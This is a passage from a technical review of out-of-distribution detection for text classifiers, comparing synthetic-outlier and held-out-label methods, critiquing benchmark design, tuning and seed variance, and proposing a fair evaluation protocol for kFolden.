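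Two further experiments fit this account. When Xu and colleagues cut the AGNews training set to 300 texts, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and with 30 texts it lowered accuracy by about 35. On TREC-10, the harm grew with the number of generated questions.

The failure occurs only when the labelled set is small and the outliers are noisy. On the other three datasets, outlier exposure with generated texts averaged 76.7% AUROC, slightly better than CoNAL's 75.6%, and lost an average of 0.6 points of accuracy. Either loss is reasonable for a developer with plenty of labelled text, but the contrastive loss is much safer with a few thousand texts or fewer.

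### Synthetic outliers for moderation and reward models

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses larger models and simpler training. Llama 3 70B generates the outliers, and Llama-2 13B is fine-tuned to predict three labels, two for the task and one for OOD. For near-OOD text, the prompt includes ID examples and requests similar text on another subject. For far-OOD text, the generator first produces a few sample problems, then uses them as examples to generate more.

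One classifier detects toxic comments on news sites, and the other detects chatbot exchanges about non-violent unethical behaviour. Each row below is a detector trained separately, in most cases with about 2,000 outliers. The "best score" column gives the lowest FPR95 among four scores taken from an ordinary classifier, including MSP and energy.

| Task | OOD test texts | FPR95, best score | FPR95, synthetic outliers | FPR95, real outliers | Accuracy, synthetic outliers |
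|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Maths problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| Toxicity | Programming problems | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.5 |
| Toxicity | Film reviews | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 90.0 |
| Toxicity | Statements about minorities | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 89.3 |
| Harm | Maths problems | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 82.0 |
| Harm | Programming problems | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.6 |
| Harm | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 | 68.9 |
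| Harm | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 | 79.8 |

The ordinary classifiers had accuracies of 92.0% on toxicity and 83.5% on harm. The largest drop, to 68.9%, is mostly due to the third label and not to poor generated text, because real outliers also lowered accuracy on that test, to 73.5%. Training a second model only to separate ID from OOD avoids this loss, because the original classifier is left unchanged. For toxicity, this kept accuracy at 92.0% and gave an FPR95 of 8.1% on film reviews, but it requires running a second large model.

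These results look far better than CoNAL's, but the generator had much more help because its prompts describe the test texts. The prompts for the maths test specify word problems with the final answer after four hash signs, which is the format of GSM8K, the dataset used for the test. The prompts for the test on minorities list the groups that the outliers should be about. The ordinary scores did not use this information. The experiment therefore shows that generated texts can replace real ones when a developer already knows what kind of unknown text to expect. The closest condition in the study by Xu and colleagues gives the generator the true missing label.

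In another experiment, Abbas and colleagues came closer to testing a toxicity detector on truly unknown text. They trained it on synthetic maths problems and synthetic statements about minorities, and it had an FPR95 of zero on programming problems. Programming was a new subject for the detector, but it is about as far from news comments as maths is.

It is also unclear whether every rejection in the table is useful. The statements about minorities are a non-semantic shift, because they still fall into the toxicity classifier's two classes, toxic and harmless. Abbas and colleagues examined 145 of these statements that the detector had failed to reject, and 111 of them (77%) had received the correct toxicity label.

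The same issue affects selective prediction. On the two harder harm tests, the synthetic detector withheld more OOD texts than MSP. On the first, when each method withheld a fifth of all texts, the detector withheld 44% of the OOD texts and MSP withheld 27%. Yet MSP left fewer errors overall on both tests, as measured by the area under the risk curve. Abbas and colleagues describe MSP's withholding of low-confidence ID texts as a mistake, but selective prediction is meant to withhold such texts.

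The method also works on reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The reward model tested picks the better answer 98% of the time in ordinary chat, but only 58% of the time in reasoning tasks. Abbas and colleagues added a small output layer that separates chat from maths and code, and froze the rest of the model so that its scores would not change. The layer was right 94.8% of the time after training on synthetic examples and 95.2% after training on real ones. A developer could use it to discard scores for reasoning tasks. Telling the generator about these tasks in advance is legitimate here, because the developer already knows that the reward model handles them badly.

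Smaller generators do nearly as well on easy outliers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, FPR95 stayed at zero on maths problems but rose from 10.2% to 13.6% on film reviews and from 12.7% to 18.8% on statements about minorities. The larger generator's weights take up about 140 GB at two bytes per number, but that memory is needed only while it generates text. The 13-billion-parameter classifier, which is about 118 times as large as BERT-base, takes up 26 GB and has to process every text.

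### Mixing feature vectors

A developer can also make outliers without writing any text. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, take the feature vectors of two messages with different known intents, h_α and h_β, and mix them:

h = θ · h_β + (1 − θ) · h_α, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1

The mixture counts as out of scope during training. It comes entirely from the labelled set, as kFolden's outliers do, and takes almost no computation to make. But a mixture always lies between two known classes, so it can't represent a text that lies beyond all of them. Real texts can also lie between two classes. For example, a story about a football club's finances might fall halfway between sports and business.

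DROID also uses outside text, filling in the more distant regions with questions from SQuAD. It uses about 500 mixtures and 500 questions in each pass through the training data. It trains only 1.6 million parameters because the two sentence encoders that supply the features stay frozen.

On CLINC150, DROID's F1 score for unknown requests averaged 95.9%, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method. The outliers can't be the whole reason for the gain, since an earlier classifier trained on the same two kinds of outlier scored 84.7%. The encoders also have a large effect. In a test on banking requests with a quarter of the intents known, replacing an encoder adapted to dialogue requests with a general one reduced F1 from 95.6% to 89.8% on unknown requests and from 90.8% to 65.6% on known ones.

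Using more than a few hundred outliers of each kind brought little improvement. Rashwan and colleagues conclude that the mixtures are often more useful than large amounts of unrelated text. But their experiment on quantity increased both kinds together, so it can't separate the effects of the two. They also say they tuned the rejection threshold on ID data alone, although the validation set they used for it included 221 outside texts.

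### Generated outliers in 2026

*LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) supports CoNAL's ranking of sources. It compares three versions of a detector for graphs of linked texts. The version with outliers from a language model did best, followed by the version with random texts from other datasets. The version with an energy score and no outliers did much worse than both. The paper's explanation is that the generated texts depend on the ID texts they are linked to, while the random texts do not.

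*Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports that when a model proposes outliers from ID images, they stay very close to those images, which helps with near-OOD detection but leaves the detector failing on far-OOD images. Its method therefore leaves out the ID images at first. The model proposes possible outliers from a text prompt, an image generator draws them, and the model then elaborates on the generated images.

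CoNAL prompts GPT-J with an ID example from every class, so the generated outliers may also be biased toward near-OOD text. They should help more with detecting a health story than a recipe. A developer who expects both kinds of input could combine generated near-OOD texts with a general corpus, much as DROID combines mixtures with SQuAD questions.

### Does generated text count as external data?

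Generated text used to train a detector comes from outside the labelled set, so it is external data by the usual definition. Abbas and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as needing no external source of OOD data. That is true in the practical sense that nobody has to find, license or clean a corpus, but the outliers still draw on the generator's pretraining data.

Xu and colleagues found that the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo generated outliers about as useful as those from GPT-2 Large, a model roughly five times its size. They suggest that GPT-Neo's larger pretraining corpus made up for its smaller size.

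When kFolden's sub-models start from BERT or RoBERTa, they also benefit from pretraining, but only through the encoder's features. A generator also supplies the information that health is a news topic, with examples of health news. This extra information is the main advantage of generated outliers, and because of it, CoNAL's lead over kFolden doesn't show that generation makes better use of the same data.

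A generator's training data may also include the test set. Xu and colleagues checked for copying by counting how many short word sequences in the generated texts also appear in the test data. For AGNews, 4.1% of five-word sequences did, compared with 13.1% for real texts from the missing class. The other datasets showed the same pattern, which makes large-scale copying unlikely. But a generator can learn what a dataset's topics are like without repeating its sentences, which these counts would not detect.

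A cleaner test would use a topic that appeared only after the generator's training data was collected, such as a new disease or product. The generated outliers could then help only by resembling text about that topic, as kFolden's held-out labels do.

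## How benchmarks and tuning distort the results

kFolden's average lead over an ordinary ensemble is about half a point of AUROC. Choices that have nothing to do with the method, such as which articles count as unknown or which random seed starts the training, can change AUROC by far more than that.

### OOD texts that are really ID

The AGNews-EXT test is supposed to change only the source of the articles, from AG News to the larger AG Corpus. But Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Text Understanding from Scratch*, made AG News by randomly drawing 31,900 articles from each of the AG Corpus's four largest categories. Li and colleagues took their OOD articles from the same four categories and, as in AG News, joined each article's title to its description. The two sets therefore look like random samples from one pool, and any detector should have an AUROC of about 50%. An experiment in *Neural Graph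 Machines* (2017) used 111,469 more examples, apparently the rest of that pool, as ordinary unlabelled training data alongside AG News.

kFolden's AUROC on this test was 53.9%. With 7,600 articles on each side, the standard error of a guessing detector is about half a point, so the two sets probably do differ a little. The two teams may have cleaned the text differently or used different releases of the corpus.

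The other reported measure is harder to explain. If the ID and OOD sets were alike, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID articles would reject 5% of OOD ones, but in the table kFolden rejects 55.0%. An AUROC of only 53.9% would then require the remaining 45% of OOD articles to score higher, on average, than 96% of ID articles. A mistake in calculating one of the two measures seems more likely.

An experimenter can check a pair of datasets in advance by training a classifier to tell them apart and testing it on new texts. If it can't beat 50% accuracy, the pair probably has no shift for a detector to find. Removing AGNews-EXT from the averages would slightly raise kFolden's mean lead over the ordinary ensemble, from 0.47 to 0.55 points.

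In AGNews-FL, the known and unknown labels overlap in meaning. "World" is known and "Europe" is unknown, so a report on a German election could belong to either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of labels are similar and think this makes the test harder. AGNews-FM has a related problem because one of its four unknown labels is "Top Stories", which describes an article's prominence rather than its subject.

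Overlap like this limits the score any detector can reach. The top stories make up a quarter of the OOD texts. If they are a random mixture of the known topics, a detector can only guess on them, so even perfect detection of the rest gives an AUROC of 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 50%, or 87.5%. kFolden's best result on AGNews-FM is 84.3%. Overlap also shrinks the differences between methods. If half the OOD texts in AGNews-FL were indistinguishable from ID texts, kFolden's lead of 0.48 points there would correspond to almost a full point on the texts that really are unknown.

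One of the Reuters tests lists three topics as both known and unknown, which is probably a misprint. If the list were correct, all 459 test reports on those topics would be in both the ID and OOD sets. Even a perfect ranking would then have an AUPR of about 81% with OOD as the positive class, but the reported AUPR for a single RoBERTa is 89.6%.

The remedy for overlapping labels is to show people a sample of the supposedly unknown texts and the list of known labels, and ask whether any label fits. Texts that they judge to fit a known label should be removed from the OOD set.

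### Shortcuts

A detector can also do well for a reason that has little to do with the task. When Chen and colleagues test short SST-2 sentences against long IMDB reviews, a rule that rejected everything over 60 tokens would probably do very well. In a test by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, differences in length gave a language model's likelihood an AUROC of 0.8%. Reversing the score would have given 99.2%.

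The results of Baran and colleagues give some idea of how much length matters. Their classifier learned from HuffPost headlines, which average 10 words.

| OOD texts | Average words | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 9.5 | 84.2 | 96.4 |
| Unseen HuffPost categories | 9.8 | 74.2 | 80.1 |
| Tweets | 29.8 | 74.8 | 92.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 133.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
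| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231.2 | 96.6 | 99.8 |

SST-2 and IMDB both consist of opinions about films, but MSP detects IMDB's long reviews much better than SST-2's short ones. Baran and colleagues think SST-2 is the hardest of the three review sets because its texts are so short. Length can't be the whole explanation, since MSP detects tweets only slightly better than headlines from unseen categories, although the tweets are three times as long. Some of the improvement on longer texts is legitimate, because a longer text contains more evidence about its subject.

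A score based only on the number of tokens is trivial to compute and should be a baseline in every comparison. If it performs nearly as well as the detectors, the experimenter can cut all texts to the same length, or match each OOD text with an ID text of similar length, and run the test again. Similar baselines could check for other superficial differences, such as punctuation, capital letters or leftover formatting.

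### Texts that the classifier labels correctly

In the newsgroup test, a post about hockey counts as OOD even if the classifier correctly labels it "recreation". Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, take the opposite view. In their example, a classifier learns the class "canines" from pictures of cocker spaniels and Labradors, and a detector rejects a shih tzu. They call this a false OOD, an error caused by leaving a kind of dog out of the training set. By their definition, rejecting the hockey post would therefore be an error, though the newsgroup test counts it as correct.

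Chen and colleagues make a reasonable case for rejecting texts from a new source. They argue that accuracy tends to fall significantly when the source changes and that errors in safety-critical systems have serious consequences, so a cautious system should reject such texts. The developer also has no labels for the new source at first, so can't know whether accuracy has fallen. The case for accepting these texts is that rejecting one the classifier has labelled correctly wastes a reviewer's time without preventing an error.

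Whether to check shifted texts by hand depends on costs. If a manual check costs 50 cents and a wrong label costs $5, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong label is above 10%. By that standard, the shifted texts would be worth checking for one of Arora and colleagues' two classifiers, which mislabelled 32.5% of them, but not for the other, which mislabelled 5.6%.

Since the consequences vary between systems, a benchmark should report results under both definitions, along with the classifier's accuracy on the shifted texts. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 book reviews correctly. One detector rejects all 1,000, and another rejects only the 100 mislabelled reviews. If every book review counts as OOD, the first detector catches 100% and the second 10%. If the aim is to catch errors, both detectors catch all 100, but the first also needlessly rejects the 900 correctly labelled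 reviews. Li and colleagues don't report how accurately their classifiers label the OOD texts in the three non-semantic tests, so readers can't tell which rejections would have been useful.

### OOD data used for tuning

Each test in the kFolden paper includes a validation set of OOD texts, and in each case they come from the same classes as the OOD texts in the test set. Any setting chosen on these validation texts is therefore chosen for the very classes that are supposed to be unknown. Li and colleagues state that they chose the temperature this way. For other choices, the paper and the instructions for Li and colleagues' code are less specific:

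| Choice | Options | Data used to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 | OOD validation set |
| γ, the weight on held-out texts | 0 to 1 | "Validation set" |
| MSP threshold | Six values from 0 to 0.2 | "Dev set" |
| Which saved version of a model to test | Versions saved during training | "Dev" |

The "dev" folder in kFolden's code contains one file of ID texts and one of OOD texts, and the instructions don't specify which is used to choose the best saved version. Choosing by ID accuracy would be harmless, but choosing by OOD detection would mean that kFolden relied on OOD texts to select its model, even though its training loss contains none.

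The threshold doesn't affect AUROC, and the temperature affects only the results with temperature scaling. But γ and the choice of saved version affect every kFolden result. If five settings are equally good on average, and each trained model's AUROC varies around that average with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five will be about 1.2 points above average. When the validation and test texts come from the same classes, much of that lucky gain should carry over to the test score. An ordinary ensemble has no γ to tune, so it would have fewer chances to benefit.

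Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, show that tuning on OOD examples can change which method wins. They compared image detectors, including their own method, POD, on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. POD measures the average distance to the training images of the nearest class. With a tenth of the usual training data and no OOD examples for tuning, POD beat Mahalanobis distance on 10 of the 16 pairs. When they tuned the Mahalanobis detector on OOD examples, POD won on only 6. Only the first result is relevant to a developer who has no OOD examples.

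The solution is to tune on unknown classes that don't appear in the test, or to tune on held-out labels, as Mondal and colleagues did for images. Each method should also get the same number of settings to try.

### Random seeds

Szyc and colleagues trained BERT eight times on three AG News topics, changing only the random seed, and used science and technology stories as OOD texts. Accuracy on the known topics hardly varied, with a mean of 97.5% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but OOD detection varied much more. Each range below is the highest of the eight results minus the lowest, and the last two columns come from their supplement.

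| Score | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Range | Mean TNR@95TPR | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.1 | 11.8 | 35.7 | 16.9 | 5.3 |
| Largest logit | 72.6 | 7.5 | 23.2 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| Energy | 72.5 | 7.5 | 23.2 | 17.9 | 9.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.2 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 28.3 | 13.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.1 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 8.8 |

Of the seven scores tested, MSP and Mahalanobis distance each ranked first with some random seeds and last with others, so a researcher who trained the model only once could have reported almost any ranking.

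MSP had the least stable AUROC in the table but the most stable TNR@95TPR. The TNR depends only on how many OOD texts score below the threshold that rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of ID texts, so the large changes in AUROC must have come from the order of the texts above it. For a system that will reject about 5% of its ID texts, retraining therefore changes the results less than the AUROC suggests, though MSP's average performance at that threshold is also poor.

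These summary figures fit two different patterns. Eight results evenly spaced over 35.7 points would have a standard deviation of about 11.7, and so would seven identical results and one 35.7 points lower. In the first case MSP is always unreliable, and in the second it usually works but occasionally fails badly. Publishing the result of every run would show which pattern occurred.

Results in other text experiments have varied much less. Over five seeds, Baran and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.3 points for MSP on unseen HuffPost categories, and between 0.2 and 2.7 points when a classifier trained on one group of newsgroups was tested on posts from another. For a half-point difference between two methods to equal two standard errors, each method needs about three runs if the standard deviation is 0.3 points, but more than 200 if it is 2.6. An ensemble should vary less than a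 single classifier and so need fewer runs, but the number still has to be calculated from measured variation.

In the image experiments by Szyc and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC varied by 50 points over ten seeds. The AUROC of the largest logit ranged from 70.1% to 89.0% across three versions of a network, all called "ResNet". Redrawing the OOD test images 100 times changed AUROC by at most 1.5 points. Repeatedly resampling the test set of one trained model takes little compute, but it would therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

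Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining preserves the boundaries between known classes but rearranges the features, which particularly affects scores that model the features. This fits their image results, where distance scores were often the least stable. It fits the text experiment less well, because AUROC varied more there for confidence scores than for distance scores.

### Rankings that depend on the test

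Even if results were stable, no ranking of detection methods would hold for every kind of OOD text. Tajwar and colleagues illustrate this with two small datasets of points on a plane. In the first, the OOD points are far from all the training points and from the boundary between the two known classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident further from its boundary, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point gives 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and near a few stray training points, and the AUROC is 100% for MSP and 32.5% for the distance score. Both classifiers label every ID test point correctly, so accuracy doesn't reveal either failure.

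None of the four detectors beat any other on all 16 pairs of image datasets. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training set, but on only 3 with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

Li and colleagues estimate the class centres and covariance from the validation set, which may also affect the Mahalanobis results for kFolden. According to their dataset summary, the newsgroup test has 800 in-distribution validation texts. RoBERTa-base represents each text with 768 numbers, so the covariance matrix has 295,296 different entries. An estimate from so few texts will be very noisy, and using the 5,600 training texts might change the comparison.

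The text benchmark by Baran and colleagues shows how the choice of tests can determine which method scores best. The table averages their AUROCs over six pairs of newsgroup subjects (semantic shift) and six pairs of review datasets (non-semantic shift). GradNorm scores a text by the size of the gradients in the classifier's output layer.

| Score | Semantic shift | Non-semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
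| MSP | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| Energy | 95.7 | 81.3 |
| GradNorm | 95.2 | 72.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| ViM | 98.1 | 91.2 |

GradNorm beats MSP by 2.2 points on semantic shift and loses by 9.7 on non-semantic shift. In a benchmark with five semantic tests and one non-semantic test, it would be 0.2 points ahead on average. With equal numbers of each, it would be 3.7 points behind. ViM and nearest neighbours also swap ranks, although both stay well ahead of MSP. An average over both kinds of shift is useful only if the mix resembles what the system will receive, so the results for each kind should be reported separately first.

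### Rotating the unknown classes

If a benchmark uses one fixed set of unknown classes, a method may do well because those classes happen to suit it. kFolden's main Reuters test treats seven of ten topics as known and three as unknown. The three unknown topics could be chosen in 120 ways, and Li and colleagues tested one. Their appendix lists the topics for five other Reuters splits but not for this one, so another team can't be sure of reproducing it. The paper also describes some test sets inconsistently. For example, it reports 800 ID and 800 OOD texts for the newsgroup test in one place, and 1,034 and 846 in another.

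Cross-validation can rotate which classes are treated as unknown, but the standard random split would put examples of the same unknown class in both training and test data. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues avoid this by putting each unknown class entirely in one fold, while spreading the known classes across all folds in their usual proportions.

Suppose 12 newsgroups are known, 8 are unknown, and the data is split into four parts. Each part gets a quarter of the posts from every known group and all the posts from two unknown groups. In each round, one part is the test set. The classifier trains on the known groups' posts in the other three parts, and the developer can use the six unknown groups in those parts for outlier exposure or tuning. After four rounds, every unknown group has been tested once, in a round where the detector had not seen it.

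When classes belong to larger categories, the experimenter holds out some classes from each category, so that the test includes unknown classes closely related to known ones. With newsgroups, this would mean holding out one or two groups under "recreation", one or two under "science", and so on. If all the unknown groups came from a separate category, the test would be easier and might exaggerate how well the detector worked.

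To check the procedure, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues first ran several detectors under many conditions and recorded which differences were statistically significant. They then tested whether their cross-validation found the same differences. The best agreement was 9.86 out of 10. All the experiments used images, so it isn't known whether the procedure would work as well for text, where retraining may cause a different amount of variation.

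This rotation still leaves the same 12 groups known. For a held-out-label method, the experimenter should also change which labels are known, because they determine what the classifier can learn from the simulated unknowns. Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale by removing each AG News topic in turn. In *Text Meets Topology*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) deliberately vary the difficulty for networks of linked texts. They leave out 10% to 40% of the classes, chosen either at random or by a language model. The model picks classes that are either similar to the known ones or as different from them as possible. For a news classifier, removing "health" while keeping "science" would be a hard split, and removing "recipes" would be an easy one.

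### Rare unknowns

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of ID and OOD texts, but a working system may receive very few OOD texts. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive and 1% are OOD. A detector that accepts 95% of the 9,900 ID messages wrongly flags 495. If it also catches 60% of the 100 OOD messages, only 60 of its 555 flags are correct, or about 11%.

In general, if a share π of messages are OOD, the detector catches a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share a of ID messages, then the share of correct flags is

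πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

The same detector looks very different as π changes:

| Share of messages that are OOD | Correct flags per 10,000 messages | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 92% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 1% |

Reducing wrong flags would help more than catching more OOD messages. At a 1% base rate, a detector that caught every OOD message but wrongly flagged 5% of ID messages would be right in only 17% of its flags. To be right half the time while catching 60 OOD messages, it could wrongly flag only 60 ID messages, or 0.6%. FPR95 and TNR@95TPR don't measure whether it can do this, because they fix the share of ID messages wrongly flagged at 5%. Setting a threshold for 0.6% also takes a lot of ID text. With 1,000 validation texts, only six would fall below the threshold, so it would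 depend on a few unusual examples.

The detector can still be useful even if few of its flags are correct. Of the 9,445 messages it accepts, 40 are OOD, which lowers the OOD share from 1% to 0.4%. Whether that justifies 555 manual checks depends on how much harm a missed OOD message would do. With 100 OOD messages, kFolden's average lead over an ordinary ensemble in TNR@95TPR would mean catching less than one more of them.

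### A fair test of a held-out-label method

A fair test has to separate the effect of holding out labels from the effects of averaging, tuning and chance. The following design would do that for kFolden.

1. Choose a dataset with at least 20 labels that fall into several broad categories. Remove duplicate texts, and ask readers whether texts with one label could fit another.
2. Divide the labels into eight known ones, some unknown ones for tuning, and other unknown ones for testing. Make ten such splits, including some in which the test labels are close to known ones and some in which they are not. Publish the lists of labels and texts.
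3. For each split, train kFolden and an ordinary ensemble with eight members, using the same pretrained model and the same training texts. Also train kFolden with γ = 0, as a control for the penalty on held-out texts.
4. Try three settings for kFolden and three for the ordinary ensemble, such as three values of γ and three dropout rates. Choose between them on the tuning labels only, then leave them unchanged.
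5. Train every version with three random seeds, and report each result separately.
6. Apply the same scores to all the ensembles, including MSP and Mahalanobis distance, with one fixed rule for combining the members' distances. Add a single classifier and a score based only on length as baselines.
7. Report AUROC, FPR95 and accuracy for each known label. Also report the share of correct flags when 1% of messages are OOD. Test changes of source separately, and include the classifier's accuracy on the shifted texts.

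Training three ensembles of eight members each, on ten splits with three seeds per split, takes 720 runs. Trying two extra settings for kFolden and two for the ordinary ensemble, with one seed per split, adds 320. At 15 minutes per run, all 1,040 runs would take 260 hours, or about 11 days on one graphics card. The single classifier needs no extra training, because any member of the ordinary ensemble can be used as one.

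The main result should be the difference between kFolden and the ordinary ensemble within each split, averaged over the seeds, since both methods are then tested on the same unknown labels. If the ten differences average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, their standard error is about 0.16 and kFolden has a clear advantage. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the standard error is 0.63 and the same average could easily be due to chance. These standard errors are somewhat too small because the splits reuse the same labels and texts, so a borderline result would need checking on a second dataset.
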